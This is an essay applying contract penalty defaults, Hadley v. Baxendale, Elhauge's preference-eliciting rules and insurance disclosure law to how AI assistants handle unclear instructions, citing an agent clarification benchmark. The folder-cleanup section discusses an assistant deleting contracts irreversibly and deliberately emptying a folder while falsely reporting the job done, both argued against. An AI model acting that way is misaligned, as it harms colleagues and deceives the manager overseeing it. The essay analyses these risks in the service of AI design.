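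The condition with complete requirements is a best case for a penalty default, because it shows what an agent could do if clients responded to the rule by writing everything down, but leaves out the effort this would take. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra helped compile the lists of requirements from the original requests and the recorded conversations between clients and freelancers, and two human reviewers checked the tasks. No client wrote such a list at the start of a job. In conversations where further requirements emerged after the initial request, an average of 69% of them appeared in the first quarter of the recorded period. The rest came later, and some clients may not have known them at the outset. Specifying a quantity of paper may well take less effort than answering a question about it, but the opposite could easily be true for a custom software project.

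### Where the questions fell short

The agents fell short mostly because they didn't ask enough. Across nine models, the client had fully disclosed, on average, only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements by the time the agent stopped. Li and colleagues excluded conversations of unusual length from these averages. Misunderstanding was a smaller problem. When the client had fully disclosed a requirement, the models later described it incorrectly 3% to 6% of the time, and incompletely somewhat more often.

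The simulated client disclosed little partly because of its instructions. It had to answer the question at hand without volunteering unrelated requirements, and if an agent asked for the entire specification, it had to ask the agent to choose a topic. A real client might have said more or forwarded the document.

In a separate comparison, Luna and Flash did worse when they could keep asking questions while they wrote the code than when they asked everything first. Luna's success rate was 26% instead of 49%, and Flash's was 13% instead of 39%. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents may have confused outdated assumptions with current requirements as the answers came in. They haven't tested that explanation, and stronger models might cope better. Still, besides taking time to answer, a late question can mean that the agent has to rework what it has already built. This gives some support to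 rules that get people to specify what they want before work begins.

All nine models completed the standard version of the test, in which questions came before coding. The second column below gives the share of tasks each model passed, and the third gives a score for how accurately it explained the requirements in a separate run.

| Model | Tasks passed (95% interval) | Requirements explained |
|---|---|---|
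| GPT-6 Astra | 67% (58–76) | 87.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% (53–72) | 84.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% (50–69) | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% (47–67) | 78.1% |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55% (45–64) | 81.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% (44–64) | 76.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 49% (39–59) | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% (39–59) | 71.8% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% (30–49) | 73.2% |

Models that explained the requirements better also tended to pass more tasks, with a correlation of 0.89. The intervals for neighbouring models overlap a lot, so their exact order is uncertain. A larger limitation is that only Luna and Flash, both near the bottom of the table, ran under all three conditions, so we can't tell from this experiment how much Astra gained by asking. Astra might have guessed better than Luna in the first place, or asked better questions.

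The agents also had instructions to clarify the important details before coding, so the results don't show whether they would have asked on their own, which other benchmarks test.

The client was also unusually good. It had every answer and was always available, whereas human clients forget things, change their minds and are sometimes away. A checker also reviewed the client's replies before they reached the agent. It sent back replies to 561 of 4,418 questions, and 46% of those replies went from wrong to right. Luna, one of the models under test, also served as the client, the checker and the judge of the explanations, but the hidden tests decided which tasks passed.

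Li and colleagues report only the cost of running the coding agent, which ranges from about 10 cents a task for Luna and Flash to $11 for Claude Fable 5.1. They measure the benefit of asking, but not the burden on the client of answering. For jobs this valuable, the benefit probably outweighs that burden. If a failed $4,000 job is worth nothing, a gain of 43 percentage points is worth about $1,700 a job.

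Imperfect questions do change the comparison for the 100 paper orders, though. Suppose a question cost 2 but uncovered an atypical manager's wishes only half the time. Asking everyone would then cost 450, with 200 for the questions and 250 for the five remaining mistakes. Declining would cost less whatever the value of *k*, because a fixed rule of "no number, no order" doesn't rely on the assistant to notice that something is missing. An assistant is unlikely to do that badly with "How many boxes?", but it might on a software project. However, a fixed rule works only for gaps that somebody can list beforehand. Every order for paper needs a quantity, whereas each of the Upwork jobs had its own missing details, and an agent had to find them before it could either ask or decline.

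## Deciding which party the default should press to speak

Under a rule of "no number, no order", a manager who leaves out the number gets no paper. That is sensible, since the manager knows how much paper the office needs. But the assistant may know something the manager doesn't, such as that the stationer doesn't take back discounted paper. A rule can only draw out information if the party that has it loses something by staying silent, so its designer has to work out which party that is. Lawyers usually introduce this problem with a case about a broken mill shaft.

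### Hadley v. Baxendale

When the engine shaft broke at Hadley's English mill, he hired Baxendale, a carrier, to take the shaft to another city by a certain date. The shaft arrived late, the mill stood idle, and Hadley sued for his lost profits. In 1854 the court ruled that a party that breaks a contract owes compensation only for losses that arise naturally from the breach or that both parties contemplated when they made the contract. A carrier would not ordinarily expect a late shaft to stop a mill, so Baxendale didn't owe the lost profits.

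Adler calls the case a model example for studying defaults that separate different kinds of party. On this reading, a shipper with an unusual amount at stake must tell the carrier before they make the contract or go uncompensated for the extra loss. Bebchuk and Shavell, who analysed the rule formally, also start from the problem that a carrier often can't know how much a customer values prompt delivery unless the customer says so.

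Suppose a carrier has 100 customers, each sending one parcel. A late parcel would cost 90 of them £10 and the other ten £200. The carrier can handle a parcel in the ordinary way for £5, with a 10% chance of delay, or carefully for £9, with a 2% chance. Competition keeps its price equal to the cost of handling plus the compensation it expects to pay.

Careful handling costs £4 more per parcel and makes a delay 8 percentage points less likely. On average this prevents 80p of loss on a low-loss parcel and £16 on a high-loss one. The extra care is therefore worth paying for only on the ten high-loss parcels, but the carrier can't tell which parcels those are.

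If the carrier has to pay for any loss in full, it expects to pay 10% of the average loss of £29, and charges everyone £7.90. High-loss customers have no reason to disclose their stakes, because they already have full cover and disclosure would raise their price to £13 (£9 for careful handling plus 2% of £200).

Now suppose the law caps compensation at £10 unless the customer disclosed a larger potential loss beforehand. The ordinary price falls to £6. A high-loss customer who says nothing pays £6 and also bears a 10% chance of losing £190 without compensation, for an average total cost of £25. The same customer would pay £13 for full cover if they disclosed.

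| Rule and behaviour | Low-loss customer bears | High-loss customer bears | Handling of high-loss parcels | Total for all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability, nobody discloses | £7.90 | £7.90 | Ordinary | £790 |
| £10 cap, nobody discloses | £6 | £25 | Ordinary | £790 |
| £10 cap, high-loss customers disclose | £6 | £13 | Careful | £670 |

If disclosure takes £2 worth of trouble, the total in the last row rises to £690, still £100 less than under full liability. The saving comes from what the carrier does with the information; the cap alone saves nothing, as the middle row shows.

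Low-loss customers could also speak up under full liability. Agreeing to a £10 cap would cut their price by £1.90, which isn't worth £2 of trouble. If the trouble were only £1, they would speak up, and the carrier could infer that the silent customers had a lot at stake. Full liability would then separate the two kinds of customer as well, but 90 people would have to speak instead of ten.

The carrier must also be able to use what the customer tells it. Craswell notes that a mass business may be unable to adjust its service or prices to individual customers. If this carrier had no careful service to offer, full cover for a high-loss customer would cost £25, the same as the average cost when the customer says nothing, so the customer would have little reason to speak. Similarly, if an assistant would order the same paper for a board meeting as for a children's party, it shouldn't press the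 manager about the occasion.

The best cap depends on how customers' losses vary. Bar-Gill (2006), in *Quantifying Foreseeability*, modelled buyers whose losses range over a continuum rather than two values. He found that when communication costs are low, the best cap is significantly higher than the average buyer's loss, so only buyers with distinctly unusual stakes need to speak. Bebchuk and Shavell likewise conclude that neither full nor limited liability is always better, and set out the conditions that favour each. Geis, in *Empirically Assessing Hadley v. Baxendale* (2005), used data on how much buyers value particular goods, including pens, Coca-Cola and cake, to choose between the rules. Someone designing rules for an AI would need the same kind of data about the AI's principals.

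### Pressing one party or both

Ayres and Gertner advise that the default should press both parties to speak if a court needs the information, and the better-informed party if the other party needs it.

In the contract for copier paper, a court needs the missing quantity. A default of zero presses both sides to state it, because otherwise the office gets no paper and the stationer makes no sale. Ayres and Gertner add that the public pays for courts, so courts should give parties a reason to settle such terms themselves. In *Hadley*, the carrier needs the information. Penalising the carrier for the shipper's silence would achieve little, because the carrier has nothing to reveal.

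Ayres and Gertner warn that penalizing only one party gives the other a reason to leave gaps and exploit them. Pressing only the stationer, who signs such contracts every week, may therefore not be enough, even though a court doesn't care which party writes the number.

Suppose the law let the buyer choose the quantity later if the contract left it out. The stationer would have a strong reason to write in a number, but the office would have an equally strong reason to avoid one. With the price fixed at $40 a box, the office could wait until March. If the market price had risen to $60, it could claim 500 boxes and gain $10,000. If the price had fallen to $30, it could claim one box and buy the rest elsewhere. An office that understood this might steer the conversation away from quantities or hurry the stationer into signing.

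A default quantity of zero doesn't remove opportunism altogether, since whichever side regrets the price can use the missing quantity to get out of the contract. But neither side knows at signing which of them will regret it, so neither can count on gaining from leaving the quantity out.

In insurance cases, courts constantly apply *contra proferentem*, a rule under which they read ambiguous wording against the party that drafted it, nearly always the insurer. Boardman (2013), in *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law*, describes a Texas case in which a policy excluded damage from "water below the surface of the ground". The water came from an underground main. The policyholder argued that the exclusion might apply only to water from natural sources, and the court agreed that the phrase was ambiguous because it didn't specify the source. The court said it had to adopt the policyholder's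 reading of an exclusion if it was reasonable, even if the insurer's reading seemed more reasonable.

Boardman replies that the phrase doesn't specify the water's temperature or colour either, and that its natural meaning is all water below the ground. Nothing in her account suggests that the policyholder wanted a vague policy when buying it. But after the damage, the rule rewarded the policyholder for finding a gap in wording that most people would have thought complete. The same could happen with instructions to an AI, because every instruction leaves something unspecified.

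### The dispute over whether courts use penalty defaults

Posner wrote in *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law* (2006) that the penalty default is "a theoretical curiosity that has no existence in contract doctrine". By Boardman's count, about twenty articles had focused on these rules by then. Ayres and Gertner had suggested in a footnote that *contra proferentem* was an example of a penalty default, but Posner concluded that it wasn't.

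*Hadley* itself gives this view some support. Johnston (1990) observed in *Strategic Bargaining* that the rule economists take from *Hadley* differs from the rule courts apply. In the economists' version, the shipper has to speak. The courts' test also allows recovery for losses the carrier could have predicted without being told, and any experienced carrier can predict that some of its customers have a great deal at stake. A judge who applies the test may only be deciding what a carrier could fairly expect to pay for, not trying to make shippers talk.

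In *On the Rationale for Penalty Default Rules*, Maskin separates the question of which defaults the law prescribes from that of which it should prescribe. He calls the first question empirical, says he has nothing to say about it, and examines only whether penalty defaults have a theoretical rationale. A reader could therefore accept Posner's claim about existing law and still think such rules would be a good idea, or reject his claim and think courts should abandon them.

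In a reply titled *Ya-Huh: There Are and Should Be Penalty Defaults*, Ayres argued that penalty defaults exist and that they should. He took Posner to be attacking the first claim and Maskin the second, though he was more cautious about Maskin, writing that Maskin "seems to claim" that penalty defaults are inefficient.

Boardman later argued, in a point neither side had emphasised, that *contra proferentem* is a real penalty default but a bad one. Many courts see it as a punishment that will make insurers redraft unclear clauses, and insurers can escape it by writing more clearly. But it doesn't reliably make policyholders better informed, and they end up paying for it.

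Boardman objects partly because courts often can't tell why a gap exists. A penalty makes sense if an insurer keeps its wording vague to gain an advantage. If the insurer just found it too costly to spell everything out, Ayres and Gertner's own analysis would favour a majoritarian default. Boardman doubts that insurers are often vague on purpose. Most of the clauses that lead to claims of ambiguity are long, legalistic and full of denials of cover, so they are unlikely to attract customers. They also lead to expensive lawsuits.

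Someone designing a rule for an AI does not have to show that courts already follow it. Ayres made a similar point in a 2003 exchange with Posner. He said that leading scholars use economics to work out which rules would be efficient, and he called it a "straw man" to suppose that they use it to predict current law. Bradley Karkkainen made a practical proposal of this kind in the 2006 symposium, arguing that environmental regulators could use penalty defaults that apply only if a company fails to make satisfactory arrangements of its own.

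Posner's claim would still matter to a designer because, if he is right, the law offers little experience of how these rules work. If Boardman is right, its most widely used example is also discouraging. Maskin's question applies to a new rule as much as to an old one, because the designer has to explain why penalising silence would work better than a sensible guess. Ayres counted hundreds of articles by 2012 that explicitly considered whether penalty defaults were preferable to the alternatives, so the symposium didn't settle the question. One possible rationale comes from the parcel example, where the penalty was worthwhile because ten customers could speak with little effort and the carrier could treat their parcels differently.

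### What the principal and the AI each know

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) studies AI systems that plan and act with little supervision. He applies economic research on what goes wrong when one person acts for another, along with the common law rules for such relationships. The first problem he discusses is information asymmetry, where one side knows something relevant that the other doesn't.

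In Kolt's main example, a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months from a $100,000 investment. Kolt asks whether the agent may use any platform, whether it has to inform the user about its activities or seek consent, and how often. The agent needs to find out from the user whether the $100,000 is spare cash or a family's savings, and the user needs to find out from the agent which supplier it is about to pay and what is in the terms it has read.

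The same is true of an order for paper, so Ayres and Gertner's advice implies pressing different parties for different facts.

| Information | Who has it | Who needs it | Possible default |
|---|---|---|---|
| The office needs the paper by Friday | Manager | Assistant | Slow delivery unless the manager gives a date |
| The assistant chose 20 boxes from one of several past orders | Assistant | Manager | No order until the assistant states this |
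| The stationer won't take back discounted paper | Assistant | Manager | Only returnable paper unless the assistant gives warning |
| Why the office bought from this stationer | Manager and assistant, each in part | An auditor, months later | No order until both have recorded their reasons |

The delivery date works as in *Hadley*. Most managers can wait, so the assistant uses the slow, cheap service, and the few who can't wait have a reason to say so. If they do, the assistant can pay for a courier. The auditor, like a court, arrives afterwards and needs a record from both sides. If either side leaves the record blank, the order doesn't go through.

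The default on returns is based on Craswell's argument about parties who misunderstand the law. Suppose the law gives a buyer only a small payment if the seller breaks the contract. The seller knows this, but the buyer thinks the payment is large, so the buyer won't bargain for more and may not buy enough insurance. If lawmakers instead set the default at the large payment, the seller can either leave it alone, which makes the buyer's belief true, or write in a smaller payment, which corrects the belief.

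For an AI, this means setting the default to match what an uninformed principal probably believes. If most managers assume that they can return unopened paper, the assistant should buy only returnable paper unless it warns them that they can't return it. A manager who hears nothing is then right to assume that returns are possible. This protects people who know very little about how the assistant works, whereas a default designed to make the principal speak helps only those who know about it.

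### How to press an AI

A shipper discloses its stakes to avoid losing money, an incentive that an AI lacks because it has no money. Kolt doubts more generally that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual remedies for principal-agent problems, will work on systems that make decisions people can't interpret and act at unprecedented speed and scale.

One substitute is to block the action. The office's purchasing software could reject any order submitted without a statement of the assistant's assumptions. This works before any harm occurs and doesn't require the assistant to care about a penalty. But something has to recognise the assumptions, and an assistant that has misread an instruction may not notice that it has assumed anything. A separate check, such as ProvenanceGuard (She and colleagues), would help.

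Another option is to make the company that supplies the assistant pay for losses caused by undisclosed assumptions. The company would have a reason to build an assistant that discloses them. But Ayres and Gertner's warning applies here too. Suppose the company had to pay for every wrong guess, disclosed or not, and the manager was unsure whether a conference would go ahead. The office would need 35 boxes of paper with the conference and 20 without it. The manager could write "order enough paper" and not mention the conference. If the assistant ordered 35 boxes and the conference was cancelled, the company would pay for the 15 surplus boxes, or $600 at $40 a box.

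The opposite rule, under which the office pays for every mistake that follows from an unclear instruction, has a similar flaw. The company would lose little when its assistant guessed silently, and if it earned a commission on sales, it would profit when the assistant guessed high.

It would be better to put the loss on whoever had the missing information and kept it back. If the assistant states "35 boxes, which you can't return" and the manager has time to object but doesn't, the office should bear the $600. If the assistant doesn't mention that the boxes can't be returned, the company should bear the part of the loss that a return would have avoided. This gives the manager a reason to mention the conference and the company a reason to have its assistant mention the returns policy. However, somebody has to establish afterwards who knew what, and a manager can always claim to have forgotten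 about the conference.

Boardman gives two reasons to expect trouble with any rule that forces businesses to inform their customers. Customers are hard to inform, and businesses may tolerate a penalty that falls equally on their competitors and that customers ultimately pay for. With AI assistants, managers might ignore the notices, and suppliers might raise subscription prices to cover compensation instead of changing their assistants. The second problem affects liability more than blocking, because an office that blocks orders in its own software doesn't have to rely on financial pressure on the supplier.

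Boardman also finds that in some cases the rule widens the misunderstanding between the insurer and the policyholder. A supplier worried about liability could have its assistant list forty assumptions with every order, including the size of the paper and the spelling of the street name. The manager would probably miss the one about returns. The duty to disclose should therefore cover only assumptions that could reasonably be wrong and would leave the principal worse off if they were.

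A designer also has to decide how broadly to assign the responsibility to speak. Craswell raises this problem for contracts, where it may be unclear which party is better informed. Lawmakers can decide in advance for a broad category of cases, or a court can decide each case. For AI, a broad rule is probably the better starting point because principals and developers can plan around it. The principal would have to disclose unusual aims, and the AI would have to disclose its assumptions and any consequences it has reason to expect.

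Some cases won't fit. The user with the failing online checkout had nothing to reveal, so the agent should have to report what the logs show. In other cases, the principal knows more about the consequences than the AI does. An engineer who tells an agent to clear an old database may know that no backup exists, while the agent can't access the backup system. The engineer should have to mention this, provided the agent has first disclosed that it can't check.

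## Choosing what happens if the principal stays silent

Even when a rule puts pressure on the right party to clarify, that party may not answer. The manager may be on a plane, or may think the original instruction was clear enough. The assistant then needs a fallback action.

An order for paper offers few fallbacks, since the assistant can't buy an unspecified number of boxes. Many other instructions offer more. Suppose a manager tells the assistant to "clean up the shared folder", which thirty colleagues use. About 200 of its 600 files are exact copies or files left behind by crashed programs, and another 250 are documents that nobody has opened for two years. The manager may want the old documents deleted, archived or left alone. Some of them are signed contracts that the accounts team needs for its yearly audit. The assistant has asked what to do with the old documents, and by evening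 the manager hasn't replied.

### Four fallbacks for one folder

| Fallback | What the assistant does | What it costs | Pressure on the manager to specify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Leaves all 600 files | The folder stays cluttered | Strong, if the manager knows that nothing has happened |
| Do the settled part | Deletes the 200 copies and debris | The old documents stay where they are | Moderate, because the manager already has some of the benefit |
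| Do what can be undone | Also moves the 250 old documents to an archive | Colleagues look in the wrong place and some links break | Weak, because the folder looks finished |
| Act on a reading the manager will notice | Moves all 400 remaining documents to the archive | Nobody can find anything until the manager objects | Very strong |

Doing nothing pushes the manager to reply only if they know about it. A manager who assumes the job is done has no reason to write again, so the assistant has to report that it's waiting. Doing nothing can also cause harm. If the disk is nearly full and tonight's backup will fail, leaving the clutter in place does more damage than a wrong guess about a few old files.

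Doing the settled part requires the assistant to be right about what is settled. Almost any meaning of "clean up" includes removing exact copies, but a colleague's spreadsheet may take its figures from one of them. Some jobs are also hard to split into parts. If an assistant moves half of a customer database to a new system and then waits for an answer, the company may be left with two systems that don't work.

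Moving the old documents to the archive can be undone only if somebody notices they are missing before the archive is emptied. If the archive empties itself after 90 days and the audit is six months away, the accounts team will discover the mistake three months too late. The assistant should therefore compare how long an action stays reversible with how long someone would take to notice a mistake. Agents may not do this reliably, since *Coding Agents Are Guessing* found that cues about potential damage affected them only weakly.

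There is a serious argument for doing something like emptying the folder, even though it seems perverse for the assistant to act on a reading it thinks is probably wrong. The argument comes from a theory about how courts should read unclear statutes.

### Elhauge's preference-eliciting rules

American courts often follow canons, or rules of thumb for reading statutes, that seem to go against what the legislature probably wanted. One is the rule of lenity, under which a court reads an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Elhauge (2002), in *Preference-Eliciting Statutory Default Rules*, argued that many of these canons make sense as a way to get the legislature to respond. When a court can't estimate what the legislature wants, it can choose the reading most likely to provoke a correction, which will reveal the legislature's preference.

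The reading most likely to prompt a legislature to respond is often the one that burdens the group with more political influence. Prosecutors can ask Congress to widen a crime that a court has read too narrowly, but Congress is less likely to listen to the defendants and prisoners who lose when a court reads a crime too broadly. Justice Scalia made the same point about the rule of lenity in a 2008 opinion quoted by Overlawyered (2014), writing that the rule places the weight of inertia on "the party that can best induce Congress to speak more clearly".

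In *Statutory Default Rules*, Elhauge (2008) notes that the parties to a contract have to clarify it before anyone acquires rights under it, whereas a legislature can clarify a statute either when drafting it or after a court has interpreted it. An AI's principal can likewise clarify an instruction when giving it or after the AI has interpreted it, so the law of statutes is a closer model than contract law for a fallback that invites later correction.

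Elhauge ranks eliciting a response from the legislature third. A court should first look for official action that shows what the current legislature would enact, such as an agency's interpretation. If there is none, it should estimate what the enacting legislature wanted. It should try to elicit a response only if both estimates are very uncertain. If it can neither estimate nor elicit the legislature's wishes, it should use rules that follow state law or keep judges consistent with one another.

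A moderate reading may do well enough to make provocation unnecessary, even under uncertainty. Elhauge gives the example of a statute with a 40% chance that the legislature wants a right-wing reading, a 35% chance that it wants a left-wing one and a 25% chance that it wants a moderate one. If a reading one step from the legislature's wishes counts as an error of 1 and a reading two steps away counts as an error of 2, the expected error is 0.95 for the right-wing reading, 1.05 for the left-wing reading and 0.75 for the moderate reading, although the moderate reading is the least likely to be right.

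Archiving the old documents is the moderate reading of "clean up", between deleting them and leaving them alone. The case for the moderate reading is stronger here than in Elhauge's example because wrongly deleting a contract is much worse than wrongly keeping one. But if archiving is tolerable to everyone, the manager has little reason to say what they wanted.

### When the less likely reading is better

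Garrett (2009) sets out Elhauge's three conditions for an eliciting rule in *Preferences, Laws, and Default Rules*, a review of Elhauge's book. The court must be unsure what the legislature would enact. The legislature must be significantly more likely to correct one reading than the other. Finally, the interim effects of a reading the legislature probably doesn't want must be acceptable.

To illustrate the second condition, suppose a court thinks there is a 60% chance that the legislature wants reading A and a 40% chance that it wants reading B. If the court wrongly chooses A, the legislature will correct the mistake only 10% of the time, because the losers have little influence. If it wrongly chooses B, the legislature will correct the mistake 80% of the time, because the losers are well organised.

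Choosing A leaves a lasting mistake 36% of the time (40% × 90%), compared with 12% for B (60% × 20%), so B is better in the long run even though it is more likely to be wrong at first. But this depends heavily on the 80% chance that a wrong B is corrected. If that chance fell below 40%, A would be the better choice.

One of Elhauge's examples is *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill*, a 1978 Supreme Court case. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 protected endangered species in sweeping terms, whatever the economic cost. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency, was building the Tellico Dam, which threatened the habitat of a small endangered fish called the snail darter. Congress had also passed spending laws with directives aimed at finishing the dam, so the Court had conflicting signals from the same legislature. The Court stopped the dam, relying partly on the plain language of the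 Act.

Congress responded the same year by amending the Act to create a process that could let particular projects go ahead even if they harmed some endangered species. The amendment didn't save the Tellico Dam, so Congress passed a second law that saved it directly (Christiansen and Eskridge, 2014, *Congressional Overrides of Supreme Court Statutory Interpretation Decisions, 1967–2011*).

The decision prompted an answer that neither side's reading of the statute contained, which was that officials would weigh projects case by case instead of always favoring the fish or the dam. A manager who comes back to a strangely arranged folder might likewise write "archive anything over two years old, except contracts", an option that wasn't on the assistant's list. The case also shows that the first correction may not fix the problem that prompted it.

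Garrett doubts how much the choice of reading contributed, because the majority and a dissent both explicitly called on Congress to act. Christiansen and Eskridge found more generally that Congress was more likely to override decisions in which a Justice had invited it to, although they don't claim that the invitations caused the overrides. If an explicit request prompts much of the response from Congress, courts have less need to choose a provocative reading.

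### How often Congress corrects the Court

The theory works only if the legislature responds. In 1991 Eskridge found that Congress had overridden 121 of the Supreme Court's decisions interpreting statutes between 1967 and 1990, though scholars had assumed that it rarely did so. He searched congressional committee reports for references to the Court's decisions and checked whether the final law had changed the rule or the result.

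Hasen (2013), in *End of the Dialogue?*, reported that the number of overrides had since fallen sharply. Congress overrode an average of 12 decisions in each two-year term from 1975 to 1990, 5.8 from 1991 to 2000, and 2.8 from 2001 to 2012. The Court was also deciding fewer cases about statutes, but Hasen found that overrides fell much faster than cases did, and that a fall in overall legislation didn't seem to explain the decline. He attributed it mostly to party polarisation.

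Christiansen and Eskridge thought that Hasen had missed many overrides because committee reports had become a poor source after 1990. They therefore also used the legal database Westlaw to look up the later history of every Supreme Court decision from 1964 to 2010, and followed up each one flagged with a label such as "superseded by statute". About half of these leads were not overrides. Their final list has 286 overrides of 275 decisions between 1967 and 2011.

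By this count, overrides were especially common in the 1990s. Congress overrode 86 decisions in the four terms from 1991 to 1999, more than 20 a term. But Christiansen and Eskridge agree with Hasen that overrides fell sharply after 1998.

The two counts also measure different things. Frost reports in *Academic highlight* that Hasen replied that he had meant to count only the cases where Congress knowingly overrode the Court. An analysis on the Election Law Blog compared the lists from 1991 onwards and found 46 overrides on Hasen's and 120 on the other. Hasen's list included 73% of the "restorative" overrides, in which Congress rebukes the Court for misreading a statute, but only 18% of the rest. Many of the rest came from large rewrites of the law in which Congress may not have thought about the Court's decisions.

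Knowing responses matter most for Elhauge's theory, because a law that happens to displace a decision thirty years later wasn't a response to it. Hasen's lower figures may therefore be more relevant. But Christiansen and Eskridge found that restorative overrides declined less after 1998 than routine updates did, so the kind of response the theory depends on may have declined less than the totals did.

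The theory depends on how often Congress corrects a reading that a court chose in order to provoke a correction, and neither count measures this. In most decisions, courts try to match what Congress wants, and Congress has no reason to override them when they succeed. Garrett points out that Elhauge assumes a correction rate of 60% to 90% in his illustration, and that he neither has nor claims to have evidence for it.

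A large fall would still undermine the theory. Suppose both chances of correction in the calculation above fell by three-quarters, roughly the fall in Hasen's averages from the first period to the last. Wrong readings of type B would be corrected 20% of the time and wrong readings of type A 2.5% of the time. A court that kept choosing B, the less likely reading, would usually get no reply and would leave a lasting mistake 48% of the time, compared with 39% for A.

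Polarisation also makes the chance of a correction depend on who won the last election. Hasen found that the overrides that remain tend to need one party in near-complete control of Congress and the presidency. His example is the Lilly Ledbetter Fair Pay Act of 2009, with which Democrats reversed a decision on the time limit for certain discrimination claims. Elhauge, however, wants judges to look for lasting differences in influence and ignore the "political vagaries of the moment".

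Christiansen and Eskridge expected overrides to recover eventually, because both parties need to update old laws. More than a decade later, Political Wire's *How the Supreme Court Broke Congress* (2026) quotes Duncan Hosie's view that polarisation has weakened Congress and emboldened the Court to undermine Congress's ability to legislate. His argument is about power in general, not a new count of overrides, but it gives little sign of a recovery.

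### Objections to provoking a legislature

Garrett thinks judges can't make the estimates the theory requires. They would have to compare the influence of interest groups and predict how long Congress would take to act, and she expects many more political scientists to testify as expert witnesses. Elhauge answers that judges don't need to make these estimates case by case, because canons such as lenity already incorporate rough ones. He adds that a court's choice affects the odds of correction whether or not the court considers them, so ignoring them would be wise only if judges' estimates were worse than random.

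This is a good reason for judges to consider the odds, but a weaker reason for them to prefer a reading they believe is probably wrong. In the example, the better choice changed when one of the probabilities dropped below 40%, and judges whose estimates are better than random may still be unable to tell 30% from 50%.

Harm in the meantime is harder for a court to assess. As Garrett notes, trial evidence concerns the case at hand. It may not show whether a reading would do large or irreversible damage elsewhere. An override may come fairly quickly when the losing side is well organised. Elhauge's third condition also rules out eliciting when the interim harm would be too great, but this protects people only if someone can tell when that is the case.

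Another objection is that a court treats the losing party unfairly if it chooses a reading of a statute to get Congress's attention. The defence is that someone has to lose whenever a statute is unclear, and that the loss does less lasting harm if it falls on people who can get Congress to change the law.

The weaker side's victory may be brief, though. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld*, the Supreme Court read statutes in favour of the trial rights of detainees at Guantánamo Bay, and Congress overrode the decision with the Military Commissions Act of 2006. Elhauge calls the override "entirely predictable", given how little political influence the detainees had. Elhauge considers it a success because it showed what the political process would produce. Someone who thinks that process treats detainees unjustly will disagree. Elhauge replies that this complaint applies equally to clear statutes, which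 judges have to follow anyway.

Christiansen and Eskridge go further in the weaker side's favour. They found that very few overrides help prisoners or the poor, so they propose that courts decide close cases in favour of whichever interests the legislature represents badly. This protects people who can't get a mistake corrected, even if the stronger side never responds.

### Provoking a principal

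Elhauge's argument has fewer obstacles in an office than in Congress, because a manager can correct the assistant in one line and doesn't need sixty votes in the Senate. The assistant may also have evidence about whether managers respond, such as how many of its last fifty notes got an answer within a day. Managers may respond at a different rate to deliberately awkward results, but this is still better evidence than a court has.

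But the assistant, unlike a court, can ask and wait. Christiansen and Eskridge suggest giving the Supreme Court a power a little closer to this. If six Justices certified an issue and the relevant committees reported a bill, Congress would have to consider the bill under a fast-track procedure. An assistant that can ask should consider a provocative reading only after a question has failed, or when asking would be more burdensome than the provocation.

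Even then, the mistake has to be one that the principal will see and can undo with little effort. A provocative reading is easy to defend when an assistant drafts an invitation and the manager hasn't given a date. If the assistant left the date vague, the manager might send the invitation without noticing. It would be better to put "DATE MISSING" in large red letters at the top. The manager will notice it, won't want to send it, and can replace it in seconds.

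Emptying the shared folder meets the test less well. The manager would certainly notice, and the assistant could restore everything with one command, whereas if the assistant archived only the old documents, a missing contract might go unnoticed until the audit. Emptying the folder is therefore more likely to be corrected. But thirty colleagues would lose access to their work in the meantime, and they can't instruct the assistant to restore it. The burden should fall on the person who can end it by giving an instruction, so the assistant should show the manager a preview of the empty folder and leave the real one unchanged.

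Deleting the old documents is unacceptable as a default because the accounts team would bear the loss, might not discover it for months, and couldn't recover the contracts. Even if the manager were certain to complain, the complaint would come too late.

A visible, minor and reversible act can still be manipulative. Suppose the assistant empties the folder, believing that the manager doesn't want this, and reports "I've cleaned up the folder as you asked". The manager will conclude that the assistant misunderstood, and will write back because of a false belief that the assistant created on purpose. Managers who later learned of the tactic could no longer tell the assistant's mistakes from its deliberate signals. Elhauge concedes that judges may not say, or even think, that they are doing what his account describes. An assistant should be open about what it is doing. It should say that its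 reading of the request is a placeholder, why it chose that reading, and how to change it.

For the folder, the best fallback is probably to do only the part of the cleanup that is already settled. The assistant can move the debris and exact copies to a recycle bin, after checking that no other file depends on them, and tell the manager that 250 old documents are still there because it doesn't know whether to archive or delete them. If tonight's backup would otherwise fail, it can move the old documents to an archive on another disk with no expiry date and tell the accounts team where the contracts are.

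## Waiting to be told or asking: how insurance law changed its rule

The manager of the shared folder stayed silent after the assistant had asked a question. People also stay silent because nobody has asked them, or because they don't realise they know anything useful. Insurance law has dealt with this kind of silence for more than 250 years. An insurer has to price a risk that the applicant usually knows far more about, so the law can make applicants volunteer the facts or make insurers ask for them. British law required consumers to volunteer these facts until 2013, and has left it to insurers to ask since then.

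### Carter v. Boehm

In 1760 Governor Carter of the East India Company bought insurance against a foreign enemy capturing Fort Marlborough, the trading post he ran in Sumatra. He had about £20,000 of goods there and insured them for £10,000. Charles Boehm, an underwriter in London, signed the policy in May. The French had taken the fort in April, but news took at least six months to reach London by ship.

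Boehm refused to pay because nobody had told him how weak the fort was or that the French might attack it. Carter certainly knew the first of these. Pearson, in *Carter v Boehm*, describes a letter warning the Company that the fort couldn't be held against the French, which left Sumatra on the same ship as Carter's request for insurance. (Pearson calls the governor Roger Carter and the brother who arranged the policy George, while the law report has them the other way round.)

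Lord Mansfield decided the case in 1766. The judgment, which *The History of Insurance* reprints in part, starts from the principle that the special facts about a risk usually lie "in the knowledge of the insured only". If an applicant withholds such a fact, even by an honest mistake, the policy is void.

But Boehm lost. The state of the fort was well known to people familiar with the Company's affairs, and an underwriter in London could judge the naval war better than a governor in Sumatra. Boehm also knew that the governor was insuring his own fort, which was a warning. Yet he signed "without asking a question", according to the judgment quoted in *French attack heralds hallmark of British law* (Tilley, 2016). Mansfield also saw that an insurer could exploit a duty that fell only on the applicant by noticing an omission, collecting the premium, and objecting only if there was a claim.

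### The duty to volunteer

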